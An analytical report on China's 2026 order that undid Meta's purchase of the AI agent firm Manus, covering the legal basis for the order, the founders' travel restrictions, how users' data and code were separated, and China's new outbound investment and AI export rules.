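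In March the NDRC summoned Xiao and Manus's chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to a meeting in Beijing. Both men lived in Singapore. Officials questioned them about possible breaches of foreign-investment rules and then told them they could not leave China, though they could travel within it. This account comes from a *Financial Times* report based on unnamed sources. Reuters' *China bars Manus co-founders from leaving country amid Meta deal review* summarises that report.

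It is unclear whether this was a formal ban. According to Fortune (2026), China routinely bars people from leaving while they are subject to potential investigation. The *Wall Street Journal*, as cited by Chambers, instead described advice not to leave for the time being. When journalists asked MOFCOM about the case on 2 April, the ministry said it was not aware of the travel restriction, according to Chambers. *China says it supports law-abiding transnational deals* (Cash, 2026) reports only a general reply about supporting companies' international business.

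Even informal advice of this kind is hard to refuse, and it gave China leverage over the deal that it otherwise lacked. Meta's purchase had already closed abroad, so Chinese officials could not stop it by withholding approval, but they could keep two of the people who best understood the agent away from their colleagues and new employer. Unlike an order about shares, a travel bar limits where a founder can work. The founders could presumably still have talked to colleagues in Singapore online, unless officials had forbidden that too.

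China has since made its power over such people more explicit. Border rules in force since 15 September 2026 let officials stop a citizen from leaving if that person has violated technology import or export rules and endangered industrial or technological security, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026). China's internet regulator said the rules target illegal cross-border activity, not ordinary travellers. No agency has published a finding that Xiao or Ji broke the technology export rules.

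The practical risk for a foreign buyer is that the founders it is paying for may go to a meeting in Beijing and not come back. A contract can make part of the price depend on their continuing to work, but the buyer would still lose what they know about the product.

### How a foreign sale became foreign investment in China

In a one-sentence order, the NDRC's security review office prohibited the foreign acquisition and required the parties to withdraw from it. The office did not name Meta, give reasons or explain why Chinese law applied. Lawyers have reconstructed the likely argument from two legal texts.

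The first is the Foreign Investment Law of 2019. Article 2, as translated in China Justice Observer's *Foreign Investment Law of China (2019)* (2019), defines foreign investment as investment that a foreigner conducts "directly or indirectly" within China. For example, an American company could invest indirectly by buying a Singaporean parent that owns a factory in Shanghai. The buyer would sign no contract in China but would control a Chinese business.

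Manus was a harder case because most of the business had left China before the sale. JT&N's lawyers treat the move and the sale as one arrangement. In their account, Manus decided to relocate its headquarters while its core business was still in Beijing, then transferred its key people and technology abroad in stages, leaving only non-core work with the Chinese companies. Each transfer was formally separate, but they argue that together the transfers moved a Chinese business into a foreign company, so Meta indirectly acquired that business when it bought the company.

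The second text is the 2020 measures for security review of foreign investment, translated in UNCTAD's *Investment Laws Navigator*. Under Article 4, investors must report certain deals before carrying them out. These include investments in important information technology, internet products and key technologies if the investor gains "actual control" of the business. A holding above 50 percent counts as actual control. So does a smaller holding with enough votes to significantly affect important decisions, or any other arrangement that gives the investor significant influence over matters such as staff, finance or technology.

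Meta was taking full control, so the control test was easy to meet. It is more debatable whether Manus was "important information technology", but the phrase is broad and officials do not have to match a product to a technical list. Manus's agent works out what a user wants, divides the task into steps and assigns them to different language models. Benchmark's lawyers had cited this reliance on other developers' models to argue that American investment rules did not apply. Chinese officials evidently thought Manus could still matter to national security.

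The weakest step is treating the move and the sale as one arrangement. The measures do not define "indirectly" and contain no rule about restructurings before a sale. JT&N's lawyers rely on "substance over form", the principle that officials should consider what a transaction achieves as well as how the parties arranged it. Courts and tax authorities in many countries use similar reasoning. This is a reasonable way to read a law meant to prevent evasion, but the text does not settle how far back officials may look.

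Sources also disagree about what was left in China. Morgan Lewis writes that the original Chinese company had dissolved, whereas JT&N's lawyers write that the Chinese companies still did non-core work. If Meta's purchase included a surviving Chinese subsidiary, the case resembles that of the Shanghai factory, though very little of the business remained in China. If it did not, China's claim depended almost entirely on work done there earlier.

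### The word "project"

Several lawyers think the wording of the order helps explain China's claim. In Chambers' translation, the NDRC prohibited the foreign acquisition of the "Manus project", not the purchase of shares in a particular company. Chambers suggests that officials treated the product, its technology and its team as one continuing undertaking, whichever company owned them. O'Melveny reads "project" similarly.

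This reading fits the result, but the evidence for it is thin. Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026) translates the same order as prohibiting foreign investment in "the Manus acquisition project". In that version, the project is the deal. Chinese investment law also uses "project" as an ordinary term for an investment, as in its rules on registering foreign investment projects. The word may therefore reflect standard wording more than a theory about technology. Chambers itself accepts that the order does not identify which companies, data or people belonged to the project.

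### Prohibition without appeal

The measures give officials 15 working days to decide whether to review a deal, then 30 for a general review and then 60 for a special review, which they can extend. The parties must not carry out the investment in the meantime. Under Article 9, a special review ends with approval, conditional approval or a prohibition. Officials can approve a deal conditionally only if the conditions remove the threat to national security and the parties accept them in writing.

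If a deal is prohibited after the parties have carried it out, Article 12 requires them to dispose of the shares or assets by a deadline, restore the situation that existed before the investment and eliminate its effect on national security. Officials could therefore demand more than the return of shares, for example that a buyer remove any of the startup's code it had copied into its own products. Manus told its users in August that it was separating from Meta. The separation raised difficult questions about shared data and merged teams.

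It is unclear how the case reached Article 12. Commentators in state-affiliated media insist that neither company reported the deal. Under Article 16's separate procedure for unreported deals, officials must first order the parties to file, and can order a reversal only if the parties refuse. The published order does not show whether Meta and Manus filed late and then lost the review, or never filed at all. Later buyers would want to know, because the answer would help them judge whether a late filing has a real chance of approval.

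The Foreign Investment Law normally lets foreign-funded enterprises and their investors challenge Chinese officials' decisions through administrative review or in court. But Article 35 makes a security review decision "final", which Chambers interprets as excluding both options. Meta therefore had no evident way to bring its case before an independent Chinese judge.

Any real bargaining had to happen before the prohibition. The measures let companies consult officials before filing, change their plans during a review or withdraw. Chambers infers that the prohibition probably followed failed talks. A researcher at an institute under MOFCOM gave this some support, telling China's state broadcaster that officials had consulted the people involved. Nobody has published what either side proposed.

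### The rules officials mentioned but did not apply

By January, MOFCOM and Chinese commentators had named many laws in connection with Manus, but the security review is the only one that any agency is publicly known to have applied. The table separates it from the others.

| Rules | Main agency | What they govern | Known use against the deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security review of foreign investment | The NDRC, jointly with MOFCOM | Foreign investment that may affect national security | Basis of the 27 April order |
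| Technology export control | MOFCOM | Sending listed technology abroad | MOFCOM said it would assess compliance; no published finding |
| Outbound investment rules | The NDRC and MOFCOM | Chinese companies' investments abroad | MOFCOM said it would assess compliance; no published finding |
| Cross-border data rules | Cyberspace Administration of China | Sending important or personal data abroad | MOFCOM said companies must comply; no published finding |
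| Merger control | State Administration for Market Regulation | Harm to competition | Press reports that officials considered it; no published finding |

Chambers includes data transfer among the subjects MOFCOM promised to assess. But in the briefing translated in Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM responds to Meta-Manus deal*, He Yadong said companies must follow Chinese law in activities including data transfer, and did not list data transfer rules among those the ministry would check.

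O'Melveny points out that neither export controls nor data rules give officials power to undo a change of ownership. The export rules had seemed the obvious choice in January, since the original complaint was that Chinese technology had left the country. But if Manus had exported something illegally, it had probably done so when it moved to Singapore in the summer of 2025, and a penalty for that move would have left Meta owning the company.

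The other drawback was the wording of China's catalogue of technologies whose export it bans or restricts. The most relevant entry, 086501X, concerns information processing. Chambers explains that for speech recognition, speech synthesis and AI interaction interfaces, the entry covers only technology designed specifically for Chinese or the languages of China's minorities. It would not obviously cover an agent that plans a holiday or searches for property in any language.

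The entry also covers services that use data analysis to push personalised information to users. Officials added this part in 2020 to target recommendation algorithms such as TikTok's. According to Morgan Lewis, the catalogue had no specific entry for language models, generative AI or AI agents at the time of the order.

Jason Jia, a consultant at the law firm Zhong Lun, disagreed that Manus was outside the catalogue. He argued that it used restricted techniques, including learning users' preferences (Caixin Global (2026)). He may well be right about some components, since an agent that remembers a user's favourite airline has learned a preference. But a licence requirement for one component would not have made the whole agent a controlled technology. China later wrote broader rules on moving technical staff and knowledge abroad.

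The outbound investment rules raised the question of how a Singapore company came to own a business built in Beijing. In January, Geopolitechs' *Is China’s technology export control really the only thing* speculated that the founders might also have failed to register their foreign shareholdings. The post estimated that fines of up to 30 percent of the deal's value, plus a 20 percent tax on the gain, could in theory cost the shareholders close to $1 billion. No authority has announced such a penalty, but the threat of one could have strengthened officials' position in any talks.

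Merger control would have been slower and more open. O'Melveny notes that the competition regulator would have needed evidence of harm to competition and would have had to publish a reasoned decision. The security review required no public explanation.

### What China may have wanted

The NDRC gave no reasons, so every account of its motives is an inference. State-affiliated commentary is a better guide than most, but it came from broadcasters, lawyers and researchers, not the office that made the decision.

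Geopolitechs' *China’s Quasi-Official Readout on the Manus Case* collects much of this commentary. Shen Ziying, a JT&N lawyer, described three kinds of risk to an account affiliated with the state broadcaster. A foreign owner might control important technology, the core team might take its abilities abroad, and the company's data might include sensitive information from China. (Shen also co-wrote JT&N's article, so the two should not count as independent support for the same view.)

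The concern about data is the hardest to assess. Manus admitted users by invitation when it launched in March 2025 and blocked Chinese internet addresses that summer, so it had only a few months to collect information from users in China. It may also have used Chinese data in development, but there is no public evidence of how much or how sensitive it was.

*The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026) suggests that officials also worried about strengthening an American competitor and about an apparent attempt to evade regulation. Morgan Lewis thinks the credibility of the review system was at stake, because a successful sale would have given other founders a template. This is the most convincing explanation of the timing. By April 2026 the technology and most of the core staff had been abroad for months, so blocking the sale could not keep them in China, but it could still discourage other startups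 from leaving.

Chambers gives industrial protection as another motive, raising the concern that startups benefit from China's engineers and infrastructure and then sell themselves to American companies as soon as they succeed. The *Global Times*, a state newspaper, said in an editorial that it hoped firms including Manus would find their place in China. Diplomacy may have mattered too, since President Trump was due in Beijing the following month, but nothing public links the order to his visit.

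### When does a company stop being Chinese?

China's supporters argue, with good reason, that if a company's place of registration decided whether China could review a sale, founders could avoid review by transferring their business to a foreign company shortly before selling it. Manus moved only about six months before Meta's announcement. Zhu Youping, a researcher at the NDRC's State Information Center, told the press that officials therefore look at where technology, data and talent came from. Zhou, who works at a private law firm, reaches the same conclusion and warns that moving to Singapore will not protect a company whose business remains Chinese in substance.

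American investment rules also gave Manus a strong reason to move, and it is not publicly known whether its founders were already planning a sale in the summer of 2025. The short interval therefore does not prove that Manus moved to avoid this review.

Critics object less to the result than to the lack of a clear limit on the review's reach. Trivium China's *China blocks Meta’s Manus acquisition using foreign investment security review* points out that the measures apply to investment within China and that the NDRC has not explained how a company in Singapore qualified. The consultancy thinks this uncertainty could hurt China, because founders who fear they can never leave may decide not to start companies there. But it also recognises that if Manus could leave freely, more important companies such as DeepSeek might follow.

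Suppose a startup leaves Beijing in 2026, hires new engineers in Singapore, rewrites its software from scratch and sells itself to an American buyer in 2033. The founders and the original idea would still be Chinese in origin, but almost everything the buyer received would have been made elsewhere. The Manus order does not indicate whether such a sale would need approval. Even Chambers, which broadly accepts China's reasoning, concedes it is hard to say in advance how much connection to China is enough.

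Other governments have also claimed authority over foreign deals, usually with clearer limits. In 2001 the European Commission blocked the merger of two American companies, General Electric and Honeywell. Its authority covered mergers where the companies' combined worldwide turnover exceeded €5 billion and each had more than €250 million in Europe. These thresholds were published, so the companies could work out that they had to file. The American case against ByteDance's purchase of Musical.ly was closer in subject to the Manus case, but it involved an existing American business with American users. The United States also had to defend its later TikTok law in public, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025 with written reasons.

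Meta said its purchase of Manus "complied fully with applicable law" and that it expected "an appropriate resolution". That position is defensible if Chinese law did not apply to a sale in Singapore. China has published no detailed finding to the contrary, and Meta has not published its legal reasoning. Meta's promise to end Manus's Chinese operations may have reassured American officials, but it did not address where the technology came from.

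The White House responded with restraint. Its spokesperson, Kush Desai, promised to defend the American technology sector against "undue foreign interference of any sort", according to Newsday, but his statement included no countermeasure. This may be because some American officials had their own misgivings about American investment in a company with Chinese roots.

The order may also make it harder for startups that have left China to raise money from Americans. Morgan Lewis explains that American investors could previously argue that a startup was no longer Chinese once it had moved. China has now asserted authority over one that moved, and American officials could cite this as evidence that similar companies are still under Chinese influence. China could then block a startup's sale to a foreign buyer while the United States stops Americans from investing in it.

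Singapore also appears to have an interest here, though this is inferred from its position and not from an announced policy. Fortune describes it as a popular destination for Chinese companies that want to distance themselves from their origins. Registering there is less useful to them if China can still decide who may buy them. The order also affected the ownership of a company incorporated under Singaporean law. But Singapore may not want a reputation for helping companies escape Chinese regulation, which critics call "Singapore-washing".

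Enforcement depends on what the parties still have to lose in China. According to Morgan Lewis, pressure could come through the buyer's suppliers and revenue in China, the founders' families and any remaining operations there. A founder with no relatives in China and a buyer with no business there could more easily ignore an order to undo a deal. *No more middle ground* (Tao, 2026) cites only a few earlier cases under the wider review framework, so officials had little practice in forcing a foreign buyer to reverse a deal.

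### Nobody asked whether the agent was safe

No official Chinese or American statement on the deal mentioned the agent's safety. MOFCOM's January statement concerned exports and investment, and the NDRC gave no reasons in April. Shen listed risks about who would control the technology, people and data, but not the risk that the agent would delete the wrong files or follow malicious instructions hidden in a web page.

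A Chinese business columnist quoted by Asia Times came closest to discussing the agent's safety. He argued that agents were becoming part of the infrastructure for work and software development, so foreign control of one built on Chinese technology and data could endanger national security. The state broadcaster similarly warned that some countries might use other countries' capabilities to attack them. Both warnings were about who would control a capable agent, and neither addressed whether Manus had tested its agent properly or whether Meta would test it better.

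Public accounts of the deal do not describe Manus's safety staff, evaluation results or safeguards, so it is not known what Meta received. If Meta bought the shares of the Singaporean company, as the reports suggest, that company would have kept any such records and any liability to users harmed by the agent, as in other share purchases.

China could have made keeping Manus's testers a condition of approval, but only if officials considered the agent's failures a threat to Chinese national security. That would have been hard to argue, because the product had stopped serving users in China. The people most exposed to its mistakes lived in other countries, and the NDRC had no duty to protect them.

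## Separating Manus from Meta: what could be returned and what could not

On 27 April 2026, China ordered Meta and Manus to reverse a sale that had closed four months earlier. By then the two companies were using each other's systems, so returning the shares alone would not have separated them. The separation took until September. It is a rare public test of whether an AI acquisition can be undone, partly because Manus published detailed instructions for its users.

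### From the June firewall to the new owners

The working relationship ended first. Citing Bloomberg, Stan (2026) reports in *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* that from the start of June, Manus's staff could no longer enter Meta's internal data systems and Meta's employees could no longer use Manus for internal projects. In a memo, Meta told employees to move existing Manus projects to its own systems and not to start new ones, because it was "sunsetting" Manus. This applied only to Meta's own use of the agent, and Manus kept serving its customers.

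Early reports disagreed about the price of a buyback. On 11 June the founders were reportedly trying to raise $1 billion. A week later, *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (The Business Times, 2026) put the price at $2 billion and added that Manus was considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China. In July, *Tencent in talks to become Manus’ largest shareholder* (Dina, 2026) described a plan to buy the company at the valuation Meta had paid. The Chinese technology group Tencent would hold the largest stake, but less than half, and the investment firms ZhenFund and HSG would also take part. Some other former backers were expected to stay out.

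Manus announced on 11 August that it would soon be independent, and on 1 September that it was. 晓静 (2026), in *Manus正式恢复独立运营，原创始团队继续领导公司*, pointed out that the company had not disclosed its new shareholding, its financing or how it had divided intellectual property with Meta. (The article appeared on Tencent's own news service.)

On 8 October Manus's parent company said it had raised more than $500 million. Boyu Capital and IDG Capital led the round, and Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund took part (AsiaOne, *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit*, 2026; the headline figure is in Singapore dollars). The reported valuation was about double Meta's price (Deutscher, *AI agent developer Manus raises $500M+ at reported $4B valuation*, 2026). Manus's annualised revenue had reportedly risen from $100 million at the time of the sale to about $500 million by June. If the investors did pay $2 billion,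 Meta roughly recovered its money, and the gains from Manus's growth went to the new owners.

### Which users lost their data

In *A Note to Our Users* (2026), Manus said that some users would lose data from the period of Meta's ownership because of "regulatory requirements in specific jurisdictions", while everyone else could continue as usual. It named neither the jurisdictions nor the rules. It gave the deadlines in American Eastern and Central European time as well as Singapore time, which suggests that many of the affected users lived in the United States and Europe.

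Manus' *Service Change Overview* (2026) sorted the affected personal accounts into three types. The cut-off was 29 December 2025, the day of the sale.

| Type | Which accounts | What Manus kept | What Manus deleted on 23 and 24 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Opened before the sale, with the same email and user details since; no paid Pro subscription, or one that began before the sale | The account, any Pro subscription and older tasks | Tasks created or updated since the sale, and links to other services |
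| B | As type A, but with a Pro subscription that began on or after the day of the sale | The account and older tasks | The same, after cancelling the subscription with a partial refund |
| C | Opened on or after the day of the sale, or with an email address or other user details changed since then | Nothing | The whole account, including older tasks |

Users had until the morning of 23 August, Singapore time, to save a backup. According to the backup guide in Manus' *Service Change Overview*, the backup consisted of two encrypted files, one for tasks and a small one for the account, which only type C users needed. If a type C user forgot to save a backup, Manus automatically emailed them the account file but did not save their tasks.

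Suppose a freelance designer learned that her account was affected. She had opened it in May 2025, subscribed to Pro that June and never changed her details, so she was type A. In August 2025 Manus wrote her a price comparison, which she never reopened. In November it built her a portfolio website, and in February 2026 she asked it to add a page to the site. In March it wrote her a tax summary.

The price comparison stayed in her account. Manus deleted the tax summary. It also deleted the website task because she had updated it after the sale. She had saved a backup on 20 August, but she asked Manus for a logo the next day and forgot to back up again, so she lost the logo unless she had downloaded it separately. On 23 August she could not log in, and her website went offline. From 25 August she could upload her backup to restore the tax summary and the website, then reconnect her other services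 by hand. According to the restoration guide in Manus' *Service Change Overview*, she could complete only one restoration, so she had to make sure she uploaded her latest backup.

If the designer had changed her email address in January 2026, her account would have been type C. Manus would have erased the old price comparison too, and she would have needed the account file before she could restore anything else.

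Only the owner of a team account, which companies and other groups used, could back up or restore the team's data. If the owner's own account was type C, Manus deleted the entire team account. An employee could export a readable copy of her work but could not restore anything from it.

User data was deleted on a Sunday, and users were invited to upload it again on Tuesday. Neither company has explained why. Manus' *Privacy Policy* (2025), which predates the sale, already allowed the company to transfer personal information in an acquisition or other change of control, but this was evidently not enough for every regulator. Manus may have wanted users to choose whether to give their data to the newly independent company.

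The deletion may also have destroyed evidence. If the agent had sent a confidential file to the wrong person in March 2026, the user's record of what it did would have been among the deleted tasks. The user could still examine that record by restoring a backup, but not if they had missed the notices. Manus may have kept logs of its own, though its instructions to users don't mention any.

### What went back to Manus

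Shares are the easiest thing to return, but Manus did not end up with the same owners it had before the sale. Fortune (2025) reported that Tencent, ZhenFund and HSG had been among its early backers, so their return restored part of the old ownership. Benchmark, the American firm that led the 2025 funding round, is not among the investors named in October, and whether it still has a stake is not publicly known. Meta had promised that no Chinese owners would remain in Manus after the sale, but less than a year later most of Manus's named investors were Chinese.

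The August deletion covered user data in customers' Manus accounts. It is not publicly known whether Meta had copied any of that data into its own systems before June, or what it did with any copies. When someone joined Manus with a Facebook account, Meta also shared information from that person's Accounts Center with Manus, according to Meta's *Manage your Manus AI connection in Accounts Center*. Manus ended Facebook login as part of the separation, but it has not said whether it deleted everything it had received this way.

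Unlike the American orders on Jupiter Systems and Emcore's chip business, China's published order did not require the owner to destroy its copies or admit inspectors. Officials may have given the companies more detailed terms in private.

Code is harder to return than shares because a company has to find every copy. Meta could delete a folder of Manus's source code fairly easily, but it would be much harder to identify a Meta program whose author had read that code and then written something similar. Meta also presumably kept the results of the internal projects that its staff moved off Manus. Meta probably had few model weights to give back, since Manus relied mainly on other companies' models.

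Meta worked harder on its own agents after losing Manus and released an app called Muse, according to Deutscher. There is no public evidence that Muse contains Manus's code. But outsiders can't tell whether Meta kept a licence to any of Manus's intellectual property, because the companies have not disclosed how they divided it.

The three founders, Xiao Hong, Zhang Tao and Ji Yichao, went back to running an independent company. Manus did not mention the restrictions on Xiao's and Ji's travel in its announcement. It is not publicly known how many of the 105 people who worked at Manus in December 2025 stayed, or whether Meta kept any of them. China could take the company away from Meta but had no obvious way to stop an engineer in San Francisco from taking a job at Meta. China Money Network's *Manus Secures Over $500 Million Funding Post China’s Rejection of Meta’s Acquisition* (2026) reports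 that Manus now plans to hire both in China and abroad, a year after it cut most of its Chinese staff.

### What the engineers could not give back

The companies were connected for about five months, including roughly a month after the order. During that time Meta's employees used Manus at work, and some Meta engineers presumably learned how the agent divides up a task and where it tends to fail. Manus's staff had access to some of Meta's internal data systems. No public account describes what either group saw.

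Like the Scale researchers who joined Meta, these engineers can't forget what they learned, even if they keep it confidential. Meta could have reduced the problem by keeping anyone who had studied Manus's code away from Muse, but whether it did is not public.

Some of this knowledge loses its value quickly. In late September Manus released version 2.0 with a new harness, the software around the language models that shapes how they behave. According to Deutscher, Manus promised it would use 23.2 percent fewer tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) on some tasks and work more than 28 percent faster. So what Meta's engineers remember about the old harness is already somewhat out of date.

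General lessons about safety probably stay useful longer. An engineer who has watched an agent obey malicious instructions hidden in a web page can apply that experience to almost any agent. If the order was meant to keep Chinese technology from an American competitor, China could not stop the transfer of this kind of knowledge. That is mostly good for the public, because people who use Muse are safer if its developers remember how Manus went wrong.

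### Whose models the agent used

When Manus launched in March 2025, its agent ran on Anthropic's Claude, Alibaba's Qwen and other models. The best evidence of which models it used under Meta is Manus' *Data retention policy*, part of its listing on the workplace messaging service Slack. The listing was online in early August 2026 and named ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, but no Chinese model. It is undated, so Manus may have written it before the sale, and it may not cover every model the agent used.

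Public sources do not establish which models Manus has used since the separation. On 29 September, Manus (2026) introduced Manus Flex, which lets customers use their own API key, a code that bills model use to the customer's own account with the model's developer. The developer then presumably deals with the customer as well as with Manus.

This could matter because a rule Anthropic announced in September 2025 bars customers under Chinese control, including companies more than half owned by firms headquartered in China, wherever they operate. Sacra's *Manus at $90M/year* mentions Anthropic's restrictions as part of the background to Manus's efforts to distance itself from China. The September rule can't explain Manus's move to Singapore, which came a few months earlier, although Claude was already unavailable in China by then.

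There is no public evidence that the rule ever cut Manus off from Claude. The rule should not have applied while Meta, an American company, owned Manus, but it could apply now. Tencent was expected to hold less than half of Manus, but the combined stake of all the Chinese investors is not public. If that stake exceeds half, Manus might have to stop using Claude. China's order would then have changed the agent's behaviour, and the harness and any safety tests built around Claude would need work.

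### Whose law and safety rules covered users

Manus' *Platform Service Terms* (2025), in force from February 2025, were a contract between the user and Butterfly Effect Pte, the company in Singapore. The terms applied the law of the user's country or region, so a Canadian user could rely on Canadian law. Manus had blocked Chinese internet addresses in the summer of 2025, so Chinese law covered few of the agent's users, but China could still decide who owned Manus.

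The terms limited the company's liability to what the user had paid in the previous three months, as far as the law allowed. Someone paying $40 a month could claim at most $120, even if the agent had deleted a year's work. The limit also protected the company's affiliates, and another clause required users to cover claims against its parent company that arose from their use of Manus. If these terms were still in force after the sale, both clauses would have protected Meta.

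The sale did not by itself replace that contract, because Butterfly Effect remained the company behind the service. The Slack listing still named it in August 2026. But Manus could change its terms at any time, so the 2025 version does not show which law applied under Meta or which applies now.

The 2025 terms also contained more safety rules for users than promises from the company. Users could not use the agent for fraud or other harmful purposes, and were responsible for checking and approving its output. Users, including outside researchers, needed authorisation to test the service for security vulnerabilities. Manus did not promise to test new versions of the agent before releasing them. The terms do not show whether Meta's safety policies covered Manus users after the sale, or what replaced those policies when Meta left.

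Some protection came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which train their models to refuse certain requests and restrict how customers may use them. That training did not depend on who owned Manus. But a model's developer can't control everything an agent does with a customer's files or money, so Manus's own safeguards still mattered. They may matter more since the separation. According to China Money Network, Manus now offers Cue, which gives agents phone numbers and digital wallets, with spending limits based on the user's budget.

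Manus's safety tests, evaluation results and security incident log are not public for any of these periods. Manus told users that no security incident had caused the August deletion, but this does not rule out incidents at other times. It is also unknown whether Meta tested the agent and, if so, whether Manus received the results when it left.

Manus may have deleted some records without being ordered to. Under the policy in the Slack listing, it kept the results of automated vulnerability scans for six months, security logs from its cloud servers for a year, and customer support tickets indefinitely. If it followed that schedule, the results of a scan from the week Meta bought the company would have been deleted by early July 2026, about two months before Manus became independent again.

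## China's 2026 rules: sending engineers abroad as a technology export

The Manus order left founders unsure how much of a Chinese AI company they could move abroad and then sell. The State Council, China's cabinet, has since clarified part of this in its Regulations on Outbound Investment, in force since 1 July 2026. The regulations restrict the transfer of technology through staff who move abroad or train people there, and let officials review later sales of overseas assets.

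The State Council adopted the regulations ten days before the Manus order and had planned such a law since 2025, according to Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *When Chinese Tech Leaves China, Beijing Follows* (2026), so they were not simply a reaction to the order. In Sinocism's translation, *Ministry of Justice, NDRC, and MOFCOM Officials Answer Reporters' Questions* (2026), officials said that ministry-level rules no longer met China's needs as geopolitical risks grew, and that a higher-level law would protect Chinese investors abroad as well as national security.

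The NDRC's 2017 rules covered only companies that invest abroad. The new regulations also cover individuals living in China, so a founder who sets up a Cayman Islands company in her own name now counts as an investor. Detailed rules for individuals are still to come. Charltons' *China’s 2026 Outbound Investment Regulations* (2026) explains that the older ministry rules still apply alongside the regulations.

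### Article 13: when moving staff counts as an export

Article 13 relies on China's separate technology export catalogue. According to Xinhua's English text, titled *Regulations of the State Council on Foreign Investment* (a mistranslation, since the rules concern investment abroad), investors may not export banned technology and need permission to export restricted technology. The same limits apply to exporting technology indirectly by sending technical staff across the border, organising people to work abroad, giving technical guidance across the border, or arranging cross-border training.

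The Financial Express' *China tightens overseas investment rules after blocking Meta-Manus deal* (2026) describes the rules as banning unapproved talent transfers in sensitive sectors. This overstates the rules, which restrict moving people only when it is a way of transferring listed technology. A company whose engineers know only how to build ordinary shopping apps could send all of them to Singapore without an export licence. But if one engineer knows an unpublished technique on the restricted list and will use it in her new job, the company probably needs permission to send her, even if she takes no files with her.

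China's law arguably covered such cases already, because its regulations on technology import and export define an export broadly enough to include passing on technical secrets and providing technical services. But in practice officials concentrated on formal transfers such as licences and deliveries of source code, according to Morrison Foerster's *China’s ODI Rules Just Changed* (2026). No rule explicitly covered relocating engineers or giving a foreign team access to a Chinese development system.

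Article 13 contains no test for separating an engineer's general skill from the restricted technology she knows. It is also addressed to investors, so an engineer who resigns and finds her own job in Singapore is not obviously covered, but a founder who arranges for the whole team to resign and start work there probably is.

### The October draft: which AI technologies China wants to control

Article 13 would have had limited effect on AI agents under the old catalogue, which had no specific entry for them. On 16 October 2026 MOFCOM and the science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue, 23 of them in AI. The AI entries cover large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing.

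荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, lists the main thresholds. The core technology of a large model would be restricted if the model meets any one of these conditions:

- training used at least 10^26 computing operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up its weights);
- it ranks among the world's ten most capable models.

The draft could restrict an agent's technology if, for example, the agent can use at least 200 outside tools, picks the right one at least 90 percent of the time, and succeeds as often when it combines three or more. It could also restrict the technology of agents that split a job into at least 20 steps with high accuracy. The draft would ban exports of models trained on what China classes as "core data", and of high-performance agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work.

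AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would still let foreigners use Chinese models through apps, websites and programming interfaces. The controls would apply when a company deploys abroad a model that contains restricted technology.

The draft exempts technology that is already public through an open release or an academic paper. A company open-sourcing listed technology for the first time would need a licence, but MOFCOM's spokesperson said it would be automatic and close to immediate. DeepSeek's V4-Pro ranks in the global top ten, but 荣 expects no real restriction on it because DeepSeek has published the weights. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, which has more than 2 trillion parameters, gets no such exemption because it is closed.

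Public comments closed on 15 November, and the controls remain a draft until the ministries issue a final catalogue. One part is already in force under MOFCOM's Announcement No. 48 (2026), which has required exporters since 16 October to register transfers of the listed technologies in advance, including transfers already under way on that date. The requirement covers selling technology abroad, licensing it for use abroad, and any deal that makes a foreigner the owner or actual controller of technology in China.

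Officials learn of a sale before it closes because it must be registered, though registration is not approval. In July, *China weighs stricter AI and chip export curbs* (Yang, 2026) had reported that the planned controls would also target foreign purchases of startups. Licences must also be registered, so a licence-and-hire deal that needs no American merger filing could still need a Chinese registration.

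### Article 15: reviewing the sale that comes later

Article 15 creates a security review for overseas investments that affect or may affect national security. It also covers the "transfer or disposal" of related assets and rights. Morrison Foerster thinks this could include later sales, spin-offs and reorganisations, even when every company in the deal is registered outside China. This would give officials a more direct legal basis than they had against Manus.

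The regulations leave it to implementing rules to specify which investments threaten security, which deals companies must report and how long a review can take. Those rules had not appeared when Morrison Foerster published its analysis. The firm warns that officials might use Article 15 to examine deals that have already closed, as CFIUS has done in the United States.

The fines are small relative to a large deal. An investor who makes a prohibited investment and ignores an order to stop owes between 0.5 and 1 percent of the amount invested. Failing to obtain a required approval or make a required filing costs 0.1 to 0.5 percent at first, and up to 1 percent if the investor doesn't correct it. For a deal the size of Manus, the text of the rules implies a maximum nearer $25 million, although the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada warns of fines of up to 10 percent, or $250 million. Managers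 can personally owe up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,800).

The other penalties are much more serious. Officials can confiscate illegal gains, order investors to sell shares and assets, and ban them from investing abroad for up to three years. Defying a security review carries a fine of unspecified size. The regulations set no separate fine for breaching Article 13, so officials would presumably punish an unlicensed transfer under the export laws. In some cases they could also impose a travel ban.

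### A startup that moves 40 engineers

Suppose a founder, Ms Wu, runs a startup in Beijing that makes an AI agent. Its unpublished tool-use technology meets the October thresholds, and China has adopted the draft unchanged. In March 2027 she moves the headquarters and 40 engineers to Singapore. A year later she sells the company to an American buyer.

| Step | Likely Chinese requirement | What remains unclear |
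|---|---|---|
| Wu sets up a company in Singapore | NDRC and MOFCOM filing or approval, and registration of money sent abroad | How a founder investing in her own name should file |
| The new company receives the agent's code | A technology export licence | Whether rewriting the code abroad ends China's claim |
| The 40 engineers move | Permission for restricted technology transferred through them | How officials would separate it from general skill |
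| Staff in Beijing train and advise the Singapore team | Permission again, if the advice includes restricted technology | Whether one licence can cover a year of calls |
| Wu sells to the American buyer | Possibly an Article 15 review, and the foreign-investment review used against Manus | Which sales qualify, how long a review takes and what conditions could save the deal |

Even the first step could take longer than Wu expects. MOFCOM's outbound investment rules normally require only a filing, but investments in industries that involve exporting restricted technology need approval. As an exporter of restricted technology, Wu would also need an official letter of intent before negotiating the transfer in detail, and then a licence before the transfer itself, according to Nye and Sun (2026) in *Beijing Entrenches Asymmetric Closed-Door Strategy*. MOFCOM's 2009 licensing rules give provincial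 officials 30 working days to decide on an application.

If Wu obtained every licence, she would have a strong answer to any claim that she had smuggled the technology out. But the sale could still fail, because an export licence permits a transfer to a named recipient, and the regulations do not stop officials from objecting when an American company later buys that recipient. Staying below the October thresholds would not guarantee approval either, since the Manus order cited no catalogue entry.

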